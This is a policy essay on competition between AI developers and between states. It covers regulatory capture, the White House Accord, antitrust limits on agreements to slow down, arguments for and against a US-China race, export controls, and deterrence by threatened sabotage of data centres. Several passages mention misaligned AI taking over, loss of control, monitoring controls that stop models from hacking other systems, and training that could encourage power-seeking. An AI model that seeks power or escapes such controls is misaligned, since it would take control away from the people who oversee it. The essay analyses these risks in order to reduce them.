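In the game between two labs, a penalty of more than 1 for rushing makes care the better choice. Real penalties are less certain, because a regulator has to notice that a lab has rushed and be willing to punish it. If the fine is 1.5, and the regulator notices 90 per cent of cases and punishes 90 per cent of those, a lab that rushes can expect to lose about 1.2, which is enough to deter it. If both figures fall to 80 per cent, the expected loss is 0.96, and both labs rush again. A lab that can escape the regulator by moving abroad at a cost of 0.5 need never lose more than that, however large the fine.

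Competition can weaken regulation because developers hide their progress from rivals, spend money to shape the rules and can build elsewhere, while governments want the growth and technology that developers supply. Economists call it regulatory capture when a regulator ends up serving the industry it oversees. This can happen without bribery or any other crime.

### What a regulator can see

A developer in a close race has good reason to keep its newest capabilities secret, and a regulator that cannot test a system has to rely on what the developer discloses. One sign of this problem is that the regulator learns of a dangerous capability only when someone else chooses to reveal it.

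The European Commission had this difficulty in 2026 with Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* cites people who told CNBC that Anthropic needed the American government's permission to share the model. Washington generally opposed giving it to other governments, so the EU had to ask for access. OpenAI had already let the Commission see its cyber model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, in May.

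This account relies on unnamed sources, and the obstacle was a government as well as a company. The Commission was also in an unusually weak position because it had no power to demand access to such models until 2 August 2026. But the July attack on Hugging Face also became known through the companies involved.

### Lobbying and borrowed expertise

A developer that stays out of politics leaves its rivals to shape the rules, so developers can end up competing to out-lobby each other. Donations show only that donors tried to influence a law. Stronger evidence that they succeeded would be a bill that changed in the direction they wanted, with no other good reason for the change.

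New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for frontier developers, partly meets this test. The state legislature passed it in June 2025. In August, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million. The fund chose Alex Bores, the act's sponsor, as its first target when he ran for Congress. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after negotiating changes to it. The legislature's version set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul's announcement gave maximum fines of $1 million and $3 million, and the final law does not prohibit such releases.

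Successful lobbying could explain this result, but so could Hochul's wish for the law to match California's SB 53, which has a maximum fine of $1 million. Developers also don't all lobby for the same thing. In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

Governments also rely on the industry's experts, since few other people understand the technology as well. In March 2026, the White House named Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and the investor Marc Andreessen to the president's council of science advisers. Their companies or investments stand to gain or lose from the council's advice. Their expertise is still useful, and without it officials may be unable to tell serious dangers from marketing claims.

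### Rules and investment

A government may loosen its rules to attract or keep developers. The clearest evidence would be a government that relaxed a rule and said it did so to secure investment or because rules abroad were laxer.

The EU's AI Act was due to impose duties on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026. In July 2025, executives of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year delay to protect Europe's competitiveness. The Commission proposed a postponement in November. The National Law Review reports that the postponement became law on 27 July 2026 and moved the duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

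The Commission also said in its proposal that the technical standards companies needed in order to comply were late, which would have justified some delay even if Europe had no competitors. The postponement does not change the separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, which matter more for transformative AI.

In the United States, several states have tightened their AI rules while the federal government has tried to stop them. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December, President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. Its stated rationale was that American companies needed freedom from burdensome regulation to win the AI race. The administration had already used the race with China to justify a hands-off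 policy, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. A later White House proposal would override state AI laws without creating a new regulator, according to *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies.

The executive order is good evidence that rivalry between countries can weaken regulation within one of them. There is less evidence that American states undercut each other. New York lowered its fines for a first violation to California's level, but not below it.

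Moving is also less useful to a developer than the example with a cost of 0.5 suggests. The EU's rules apply to models that companies offer in Europe, wherever they built them, so a developer can escape the rules only by giving up its European customers. This protects large markets better than small ones, and it means that a government can overestimate how many companies would leave.

### Governments as customers

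Governments buy AI as well as regulate it. A government that depends on a few suppliers may hesitate to punish them, and as a customer it may want fewer limits on AI than a regulator would. Signs of this would include an agency continuing to buy from a company it considers dangerous, or pressing a supplier to remove safeguards.

In early 2026, the US Defense Department demanded the right to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In a statement on 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the department had threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk and to use the Defense Production Act to force it to drop these limits. He pointed out that the department was treating Claude as a security risk and as essential to national security at the same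 time.

The next day, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Defense Department up to six months to phase them out. Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement with the department. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation under a different law.

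The phase-out suggests some dependence on this supplier, but the government was willing to lose it. The dispute is better evidence that competition weakens limits set by a single company, because a customer can reject them more easily when a rival is ready to take the contract. OpenAI said its agreement contained similar limits, so it is unclear how much the department gained by switching. A law that set the same limits for every supplier would have prevented the department from avoiding them by changing suppliers.

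### The White House Accord

The federal government's main response to the incidents of summer 2026 was a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September. ynet's *בכירי חברות ה-AI חתמו על הסכם עם טראמפ* lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Brockman, Elon Musk and Huang. Musk signed for xAI. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

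The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces much of the text. Each company agrees to have

1. internal controls that monitor its models during training and deployment, and that prevent them from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways,
2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work,
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator, and
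4. an independent committee of its board that receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The companies will also meet to set safety standards. The accord says it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. It does not slow the race in Gan's model because it has no penalties and no limits on speed. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that it names no common auditor or testing method. Each company therefore hires its own auditor, who has a financial reason not to upset the client. Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when issuers paid for the ratings of their own securities.

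Implementation has begun slowly. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that officials met the six companies on 3 December. The companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for their controls by 31 December 2026. They committed to minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have the board committee meet by the same date. These deadlines are for setting up the checks and do not yet show whether the checks work.

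Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a law firm's summary, the force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, or until about the beginning of February 2027.

Earlier voluntary pledges had mixed results. Companies that made safety commitments to the Biden administration reported progress on some of them, including tests in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. But after the 2024 election, FedScoop asked 16 signatories whether they would keep their promises, and only some explicitly said yes (*Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*). Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. Even if a company keeps a voluntary promise for years, its rivals cannot count on that when they decide how fast to develop their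 own AI.

### What binding rules add

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers of frontier AI to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. Illinois also has a frontier AI law, SB 315. The EU requires more of developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who must test them, reduce their risks and secure them against theft.

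| | Outside check | Maximum penalty | Control over speed or release |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | An auditor that the company hires | None | None |
| California's SB 53 | Incident reports to the state | $1 million per violation | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | Incident reports to the state, usually within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | The Commission can demand documents and test models | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The Commission can restrict a model or withdraw it from the market |

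The state fines are small for the companies they cover. California's main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. The fine alone would not deter a lab that expected to gain more than this by rushing. The published information may matter more, since investors, customers and courts can use it.

The EU's penalties are much closer to what the game between two labs requires, and its power to withdraw a model could cost a developer more than any fine. But the Commission has only been able to use its enforcement powers since August 2026, and it can withdraw a model only from the European market. After a withdrawal, the developer could still train the model further or use it internally to build a successor. None of the four sets a general limit on how fast developers may advance.

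### Why developers ask for rules

Some developers ask for more regulation, which would be hard to explain if they only wanted weak rules. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it became law. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory tests for cyber risks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), also calls for mandatory risk assessments. OpenAI called for mandatory national rules in September.

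The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it can keep competitors out. On this reading, Anthropic's support for strict rules is evidence of regulatory capture. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, compares Anthropic to a drug company designing an approval process so expensive that no maker of generic drugs could enter the market. The article objects especially to restrictions on open models, which anyone can download and which compete with Anthropic's paid service. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is more sympathetic to regulation. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the leading company set the pace.

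The other reading is that Anthropic believes its own warnings and wants rivals to bear the same costs. SB 53 fits this reading fairly well, because its revenue threshold spares small developers most of the cost, whereas a law meant to keep out start-ups would impose it on them. According to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei also opposes a broad federal override of state laws and treats his own proposals as a minimum. He is therefore not offering to accept weak national rules in exchange for ending stricter state ones.

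This is not conclusive, because a large company can handle many different state laws more easily than a small one can. A developer's support would be more convincing if the rule burdened it more than it did its competitors, as a limit that applied only to the leading company would. Support for a rule the company already follows is much weaker evidence.

"Capture" can refer to two predictions. One is that developers will press for weak rules, in which case the public needs stronger ones. The other is that leading developers will press for strict rules that shut others out, and the remedy is then rules with thresholds and low fixed costs. Leading the Future's campaign fits the first prediction, and critics see the second in Anthropic's proposals. The industry is divided, so neither prediction describes all of it.

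### When a slowdown looks like a cartel

Developers who distrust regulators could try to agree among themselves to slow down, but competition law limits such agreements. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that courts automatically condemn some kinds of agreement, including those between rivals to fix prices or limit output. Courts judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm.

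An agreement to develop AI more slowly could count as a limit on output under antitrust law, and good intentions might not make it legal. In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers whose members refused to compete on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work, but the court did not accept public safety as a defence. The law firm Holland & Knight expects a court to treat companies more favourably if they fund safety research together while each sets its own schedule.

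On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI (now also known as SpaceXAI). *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the companies agreed to slow down when the companies' leaders publicly backed Amodei's first essay on pacing. The subscribers say a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable, but they do not object to companies slowing down individually.

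They would have to prove an agreement, and public support for an idea may not count as one. They also cite the July statement by AI company employees, but it asked the government to act, and American courts generally protect joint requests for legislation.

Some critics think AI companies are using safety as an excuse to avoid competition. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, called the request for an antitrust exemption a pretext for a cartel. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* quotes Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, as saying "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulations and an exemption. Having both would protect these companies from competition with newcomers and with each other.

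This suspicion has some basis. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Keeping that advantage makes a joint slowdown acceptable to companies, but it is also what companies in a cartel want. A slowdown that only delayed better products would leave customers worse off, while one that prevented a catastrophe could be worth far more to them than a faster upgrade. A court would find it difficult to tell the two kinds of slowdown apart in advance.

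David Lawrence, a former policy director at the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and competition in the long run. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the labs have made things harder for themselves by talking about slowing down, when they could have proposed common safety procedures that delayed releases as a side effect. Clubic, which quotes both, also recalls a case in which competition law protected the public. The European Commission fined carmakers about a billion dollars after they had worked together on cleaner exhaust systems and agreed not to do better than the law required. A common AI safety standard could likewise limit how careful companies try to be.

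### What an exemption or a rule would change

Companies can already cooperate a good deal on safety without new legislation. In 2014, the US antitrust agencies said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break antitrust law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests that the same approach could cover AI incidents, vulnerabilities and defences. Discussing capabilities, release dates and spending on training is legally riskier, because companies compete on these.

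The antitrust agencies have left companies with little general guidance. *The “Safety” Cartel* (aicentral) reports that they withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026. Stanley Woodward, who heads the antitrust division, has since invited labs to bring him specific concerns. The companies disagree about what they need. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver, while Sam Altman of OpenAI said that companies need not wait for one to begin safety work (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*). In October, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

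The options differ in whom they protect and whom they bind.

| | Protection from federal agencies | Protection from private lawsuits | Effect on a rival that refuses to slow down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency guidance, or a letter about a specific plan | Usually, if companies stay within it | None, though it may persuade a court | None |
| An exemption passed by Congress | Yes, within its terms | Yes, within its terms | None |
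| A law that limits every developer's speed | Companies need no agreement | Companies need no agreement | The limit applies to it too |

In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of a panel of antitrust experts opposed an exemption, and many wanted guidance. One recalled that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that reduce competition. Another doubted that the 1978 ruling lets agencies weigh safety against lost competition, and preferred guidance because agencies can change it more easily than Congress can change a law.

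Which option would be enough depends on the game the developers are in. In a stag hunt, permission to talk and to verify could assure each developer that the others will cooperate. In a prisoner's dilemma, an exemption would help only if it also made the agreement enforceable, since courts do not enforce illegal agreements between competitors.

The mutual restraint described in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* does not require companies to make an agreement, and American law generally allows a company to follow a competitor's lead if it decides independently. Companies would still need to know about each other's internal progress, and exchanging that information privately could look like collusion. Having an outside evaluator publish its findings would carry less legal risk. The White House Accord does not require this, and Gan notes that the signatories' regular meetings on standards may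 also raise antitrust concerns.

A legal limit on the speed of AI development would avoid the antitrust problems of an agreement between companies, and it would bind companies that would never sign one. But it would need a regulator that could measure capability inside every lab, resist lobbying over where to set the limit, and enforce it against companies the government depends on. Exempting such agreements from antitrust law would require less of the government but would let the leading developers decide how much caution is enough.

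## How rivalry between states raises the pressure

A national limit on the speed of AI development binds only the developers that a government can regulate. A government that fears a foreign rival may refuse to set one, or even pay its own developers to go faster. Competition between companies then becomes part of competition between states, which have no court or regulator above them to enforce an agreement between them.

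### The security dilemma

In a security dilemma, one state's effort to protect itself makes another state feel less safe. Suppose a state builds AI systems that find weaknesses in its own computer networks. The same systems could find weaknesses in a rival's networks, so the rival builds similar ones. The first state takes this as a sign of hostile intent and invests more. Both states have then spent money without becoming safer, even though each only wanted to defend itself.

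AI is especially prone to this problem because outsiders find it hard to measure. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise. A satellite can photograph a data centre but cannot show whether the chips inside are being used to design medicines or weapons. States that cannot tell who is ahead may prepare for the worst. Albert Einstein said after the Second World War that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

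This fear affects developers partly through funding. In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Rivalry also encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for one developer to tell whether another has slowed down. Export controls on chips determine which developers can train the largest systems.

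Developers can also argue that slowing down would hand the lead to a rival state. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reports that OpenAI cited the race with China in arguing against restrictions on the use of copyrighted material. Rendall and colleagues compare such lobbying to past cases in which groups with inside knowledge exaggerated foreign threats and stood to gain from doing so. But a company can also profit from a true warning, so the argument for racing needs to be judged on its merits.

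### The case for racing

The argument has four premises, and its defenders can say something substantial for each.

1. **AI gives a decisive advantage.** AGI could do most kinds of work, including research, and its owner could run many copies at once. Economic and technological superiority would then become military superiority. A state might gain what the literature calls a decisive strategic advantage, enough power to dominate all others.
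2. **The rival will race anyway.** A prize this large is too important for any state to ignore. A state that holds back on the strength of a promise may discover too late that its rival broke it.
3. **A lead can be kept.** Once AI systems speed up AI research, the state with the best systems improves them fastest. A lead of a few months could then grow instead of shrinking.
4. **The leader can spend its lead on safety.** A state with no lead cannot afford to pause, while one that is well ahead can stop to fix problems.

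Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this case in 2024. Rendall and colleagues quote his claim that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". He wanted the United States to use part of its lead for extra safety work while AI was improving itself, and then to negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. The race model by Armstrong and colleagues gives this some support, because its leader can take more safety precautions the further ahead it is.

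Defenders of rapid AI development also argue that slowing it would slow safety research, because researchers learn more from studying powerful systems than weak ones, and powerful systems may help with the research. Many also think it matters who develops AGI first. Altman and Amodei have both said that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do.

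The argument needs all four premises. If each had a 70 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all four being true would be about 24 per cent. A one in four chance of preventing permanent domination by a hostile state could still justify a large sacrifice, so this figure alone does not refute the argument, but it makes the harm racing could do matter a great deal.

### Which premises the critics deny

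Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is against a state's own interest, even for the likely winner. They begin by accepting that AGI would be decisive, then list five ways a race could still end in catastrophe: a takeover by misaligned AI, misuse of AI that works as intended, a preventive war, a series of disruptions that leads to collapse, and a gradual transfer of power from people to machines. Solving technical alignment would directly remove only the first. Preventing the others also requires laws, treaties and institutional changes, which faster computers do little to speed up.

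Their objection to the fourth premise is that racing uses up the lead that was supposed to leave time for safety work. Much safety research consists of tests that show when a system has become too dangerous to develop further, and these tests are of little use to a state that will not stop. If racing doubles the pace of development, it also halves the time researchers have to learn from each generation of systems before the next one replaces it. So even if safety work needs powerful systems, it may benefit more from having them for longer than from having them sooner.

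Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more tentative about the first and third premises. A state may need to be many steps ahead of a rival, not just one, to dominate it. Such a lead would be hard to keep because the rival could steal the finished model. They put AI companies' security at about level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, where level 5 can withstand the most capable states. A rival could also sabotage the leader's data centres. AI that improved itself very quickly might still create a large lead, but they leave open how likely that is.

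They deny the second premise more firmly. No state is certain to race, and a state that starts racing gives its rival a reason to race too. To show how this affects the argument, they start with a prisoner's dilemma and change the payoffs in three steps. Each row gives the payoffs to one state.

| Version of the game | Neither races | Only this state races | Both race | Only the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
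| As defenders of racing see it | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| With the dangers of a race added | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| With a less decisive prize | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| With the benefits of cooperation added | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first change makes a race worse for both states but gives neither a reason to hold back, since racing still gives each a better outcome whatever the rival does. The second change has less effect than the paper suggests. In the third row, racing is as good as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races. A state with any doubt that its rival will hold back would therefore still race.

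Only the last change turns the game into a stag hunt. If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 5*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), so holding back is better when *p* is above one third. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of the numbers matters, so one third is an illustration. Their conclusion depends on mutual restraint being worth more than winning alone, and the extra value comes mainly from cooperation that the states have not yet achieved. Someone could accept every danger they list and still favour racing because no agreement seemed likely to hold.

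Rendall and colleagues take no position on what a state should do if it is certain its rival will race. The answer depends on whether losing is worse than both states racing. If both racing were worth −1 in the last row, holding back would be the better choice whatever the rival did. Someone who expects a race to end in human extinction might accept that number, but someone who thinks permanent rule by a hostile state would be just as bad would not. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind, much as some people said "Better dead than Red" during the Cold War.

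### Three ways to lose

Rendall and colleagues describe three dangers for the United States if it starts a race with China. It could lose the race, it could provoke a war, or both countries could lose control of AI. Two of the three authors also wrote *Against racing to AGI*, so the papers are not independent. The later paper pays more attention to war.

Rendall and colleagues argue that the first premise is also a reason not to race, because the more decisive winning would be, the more reason a state has to attack a rival that is about to win. A state that mistakenly believed winning would be decisive would have the same reason to attack. They also give reasons to doubt that a state would do so. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. They think an attack would be more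 likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed, or during a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner's plan would require the United States to reach superintelligence without provoking an attack, and then to persuade China to accept its safety rules, or disarm China, without unacceptable losses. The United States would also have to want those rules, and they think the Trump administration has shown little concern about alignment. The White House Accord of September 2026 is weak evidence to the contrary, though it is voluntary. Rendall and colleagues add that a monopoly on superintelligence could help someone become a dictator within the United States.

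| Premise | *Against racing to AGI* | The "triple risk" paper |
|---|---|---|
| AI gives a decisive advantage | Doubts it | Accepts that it might, and sees a cause of war in this |
| The rival will race anyway | Denies it | Denies it for China so far |
| A lead can be kept | Doubts it | Sees no guarantee that the United States would win |
| The leader can spend its lead on safety | Denies it | Denies that the leader could count on doing so |

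Both papers say that China does not seem to be racing towards AGI. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum pointed to low government investment in the most advanced systems, the movement of researchers between countries, and the many models that developers let anyone download. Rendall and colleagues add that neither China nor the United States has imposed the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. Both papers rely heavily on Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who found that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence originated and spread almost entirely through people and organisations linked to the United States.

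This evidence concerns what governments say and do in public. A secret program might leave few traces, and the Soviet Union ran its biological weapons program in closed cities missing from most maps. Rendall and colleagues also cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. The evidence therefore counts against the claim that China is certain to race, but not against the weaker claim that it would race if it saw the United States nearing a decisive lead. The critics accept the weaker claim, which is why they want the United States to avoid provoking a race.

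### What states know about each other

Formal models help to show when a lead makes a race between states safer. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, start from the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which the team with the highest capability minus safety always wins. They limit the race to two states and add luck. If a state's performance is ahead by *L*, its chance of winning is

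1/(1 + e^(−*mL*)).

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race, meaning how reliably better performance wins. This differs from a decisive strategic advantage, which is what the winner gets. A state with a lead of 0.2 has a 55 per cent chance of winning if *m* is 1, 77 per cent if it is 6 and 98 per cent if it is 20. A state gains little by cutting safety when *m* is low, and so takes few risks, but a small cut can win the race when *m* is high.

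Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that decisiveness is high when a new technology builds on an existing one. If AI keeps improving predictably as developers use more chips, decisiveness may be high in a race to build it. As estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb narrowed in the early 1940s, the American government grew more confident of success and spent far more on the project. The physicists went ahead with the first test in 1945 although some still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere.

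States that learn a rival's capability compete less if they are far apart, but cut safety to get ahead if they are close. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, where luck plays no part, the second effect is usually stronger. When luck does matter, the result depends on decisiveness (*m*), or how strongly a lead determines who wins, because close rivals gain less from cutting corners if the outcome is partly a matter of chance. In one example with high enmity, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge when *m* is above about 6, and safer when it is below.

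Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the Cold War. After the Soviet Union publicly launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, the United States gave more priority to its own satellite program, which was only four months behind. In the missile race, the US Air Force wrongly believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly in response. By 1961, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4.

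The missile case fits the model less well than they suggest. The United States learned of its mistake in 1961 but had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so it built most of them after it knew it was ahead. These cases also mostly show states spending more or moving faster, and a state can do either without cutting safety.

One extension of the model counts the loser's precautions as well as the winner's. This is particularly relevant to AI, because every country that trains and tests dangerous systems adds to the risk. When both states' precautions matter equally, each state gains less from its own care. If neither state knows its own capability and enmity is 0.9, both choose only 55 per cent as much safety as they would if the winner's precautions alone mattered. This figure applies only if they would have chosen less than maximum safety in the winner-only case.

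### When safer technology leads to more risk

States can also wait until they understand a technology better. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that gain knowledge over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A state that has fully mastered the technology can deploy it without danger. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers a state's payoff by *e*, its enmity, which is less than 1.

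Making the technology safer can increase the total risk in this model, because states then take chances they would otherwise have avoided. In one example, enmity is 0.3 and one state starts ahead. If deploying the most powerful version carries a 25 per cent chance of disaster, the states can avoid deploying it until they have mastered it. Before then, they deploy only a weaker version, and only if the state that is behind catches up. The total chance of disaster is about 4 per cent. If safety research lowers the danger of the most powerful version to 15 per cent, both states deploy it immediately, and the total chance rises to about 16 per cent.

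In the model by Stafford and colleagues, sharing alignment knowledge with a rival reliably helps only once the technology is already fairly safe. The required level of safety is lower when enmity is high, because bitter rivals already take more risks, so sharing reduces their caution less. This complicates a proposal by Rendall and colleagues that states should share what they learn about alignment even without a treaty. No state gains if its rival loses control of superintelligence, so sharing seems to serve both. As a precedent, they point out that the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

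A close race can also be safer than one with a clear leader. If enmity is high and the trailing state still has a reasonable chance of winning, it may gamble on a risky AI system to overtake the leader, but it has less reason to do so once it has caught up. If enmity is moderate, or the trailing state is too far behind to win, it waits, and catching up makes the race more dangerous. The danger is therefore greatest when a hostile rival is behind but can still compete.

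### Export controls

Export controls are the main tool for keeping a rival behind without developing AI faster at home. According to Stafford and colleagues, the United States tightened its limits on semiconductor sales to China in 2022. It also barred companies that took its new chip subsidies from building the most advanced factories there. China has invested heavily in making its own chips.

A government can use export controls either to win a race or to gain time for caution. Whether they make the race safer depends on how the rival reacts. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader's safety is its lead divided by enmity, so a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5 give a safety level of 0.4. If controls increase the lead to 0.3, safety rises to 0.6. But if they also raise enmity to 0.9, safety falls from the original 0.4 to 0.33.

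The controls have caused resentment. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), which Ó hÉigeartaigh led with Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, criticises "export controls and technological blockades" as part of a zero-sum mindset that leaves less room for cooperation. It also says that controls have failed to stop AI from spreading. Chinese companies and research institutes contributed to the report, but it is not a statement by the Chinese government.

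American policy has not been consistent either. Rendall and colleagues note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its export controls, for example by letting Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. They take this as a sign that the United States is not fully committed to a race. The loosening could equally reflect pressure from chip companies, which lose customers when the controls are strict.

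### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that states should threaten to disable each other's most dangerous AI projects instead of racing. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe it, a state that saw a rival approaching superintelligence would start with secret sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical strikes on data centres. If every state expected this, none would try to build superintelligence.

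The threat of sabotage deters a state only if the sabotage is likely to succeed. If superintelligence is worth 100 to a state and the project costs 20, the state will try to build it unless the chance of losing the project to sabotage is above 80 per cent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect states to protect important projects much better than companies protect theirs now, perhaps with AI systems that find and repair weaknesses. Deterrence might then fail, or depend entirely on missiles.

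Deterrence also requires that states can see one another's projects. Very large data centres are hard to hide, but better algorithms and chips will let developers get the same results from smaller ones, and developers may learn to spread training over many small sites. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore think deterrence could slow AI for a time but not stop it. Hidden projects could also lead a state to attack a data centre because it wrongly believed that its rival was training a forbidden system there.

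Another condition is a clear threshold, so that each side knows which actions would lead to an attack. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually and nobody agrees on how to measure it. Each side must also believe that the other considers the threshold worth fighting over. A government that regards superintelligence as science fiction will not take the threat seriously and could cross the threshold without noticing.

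Escalation also has to stay limited. Secret sabotage may be too weak to stop a well-defended project, and a missile strike on a nuclear power could start a nuclear war. Rendall and colleagues' doubt about preventive war applies here too, because a rival may not believe that a state would take such a risk over a data centre, and so may not be deterred.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not reject the idea, because a race would also increase the risk of nuclear war and they cannot say which risk is greater. Deterrence might allow several more years for safety research and negotiations. But states might use those years to train AI systems to watch and outmanoeuvre their rivals, and that training could encourage the power-seeking that alignment researchers want to prevent. They are more confident about cooperation.

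### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that on 25 September the US government announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The next exchange was due by November.

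The two governments described the talks differently. According to the United States, both sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The Chinese statement, published a day later, called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", and Beijing said only that it valued Washington's use of "super intelligence". The difference could matter because talks about superintelligence suggest a focus on the most powerful future systems, while talks about AI could also cover chips, trade and access to technology, where China has complaints.

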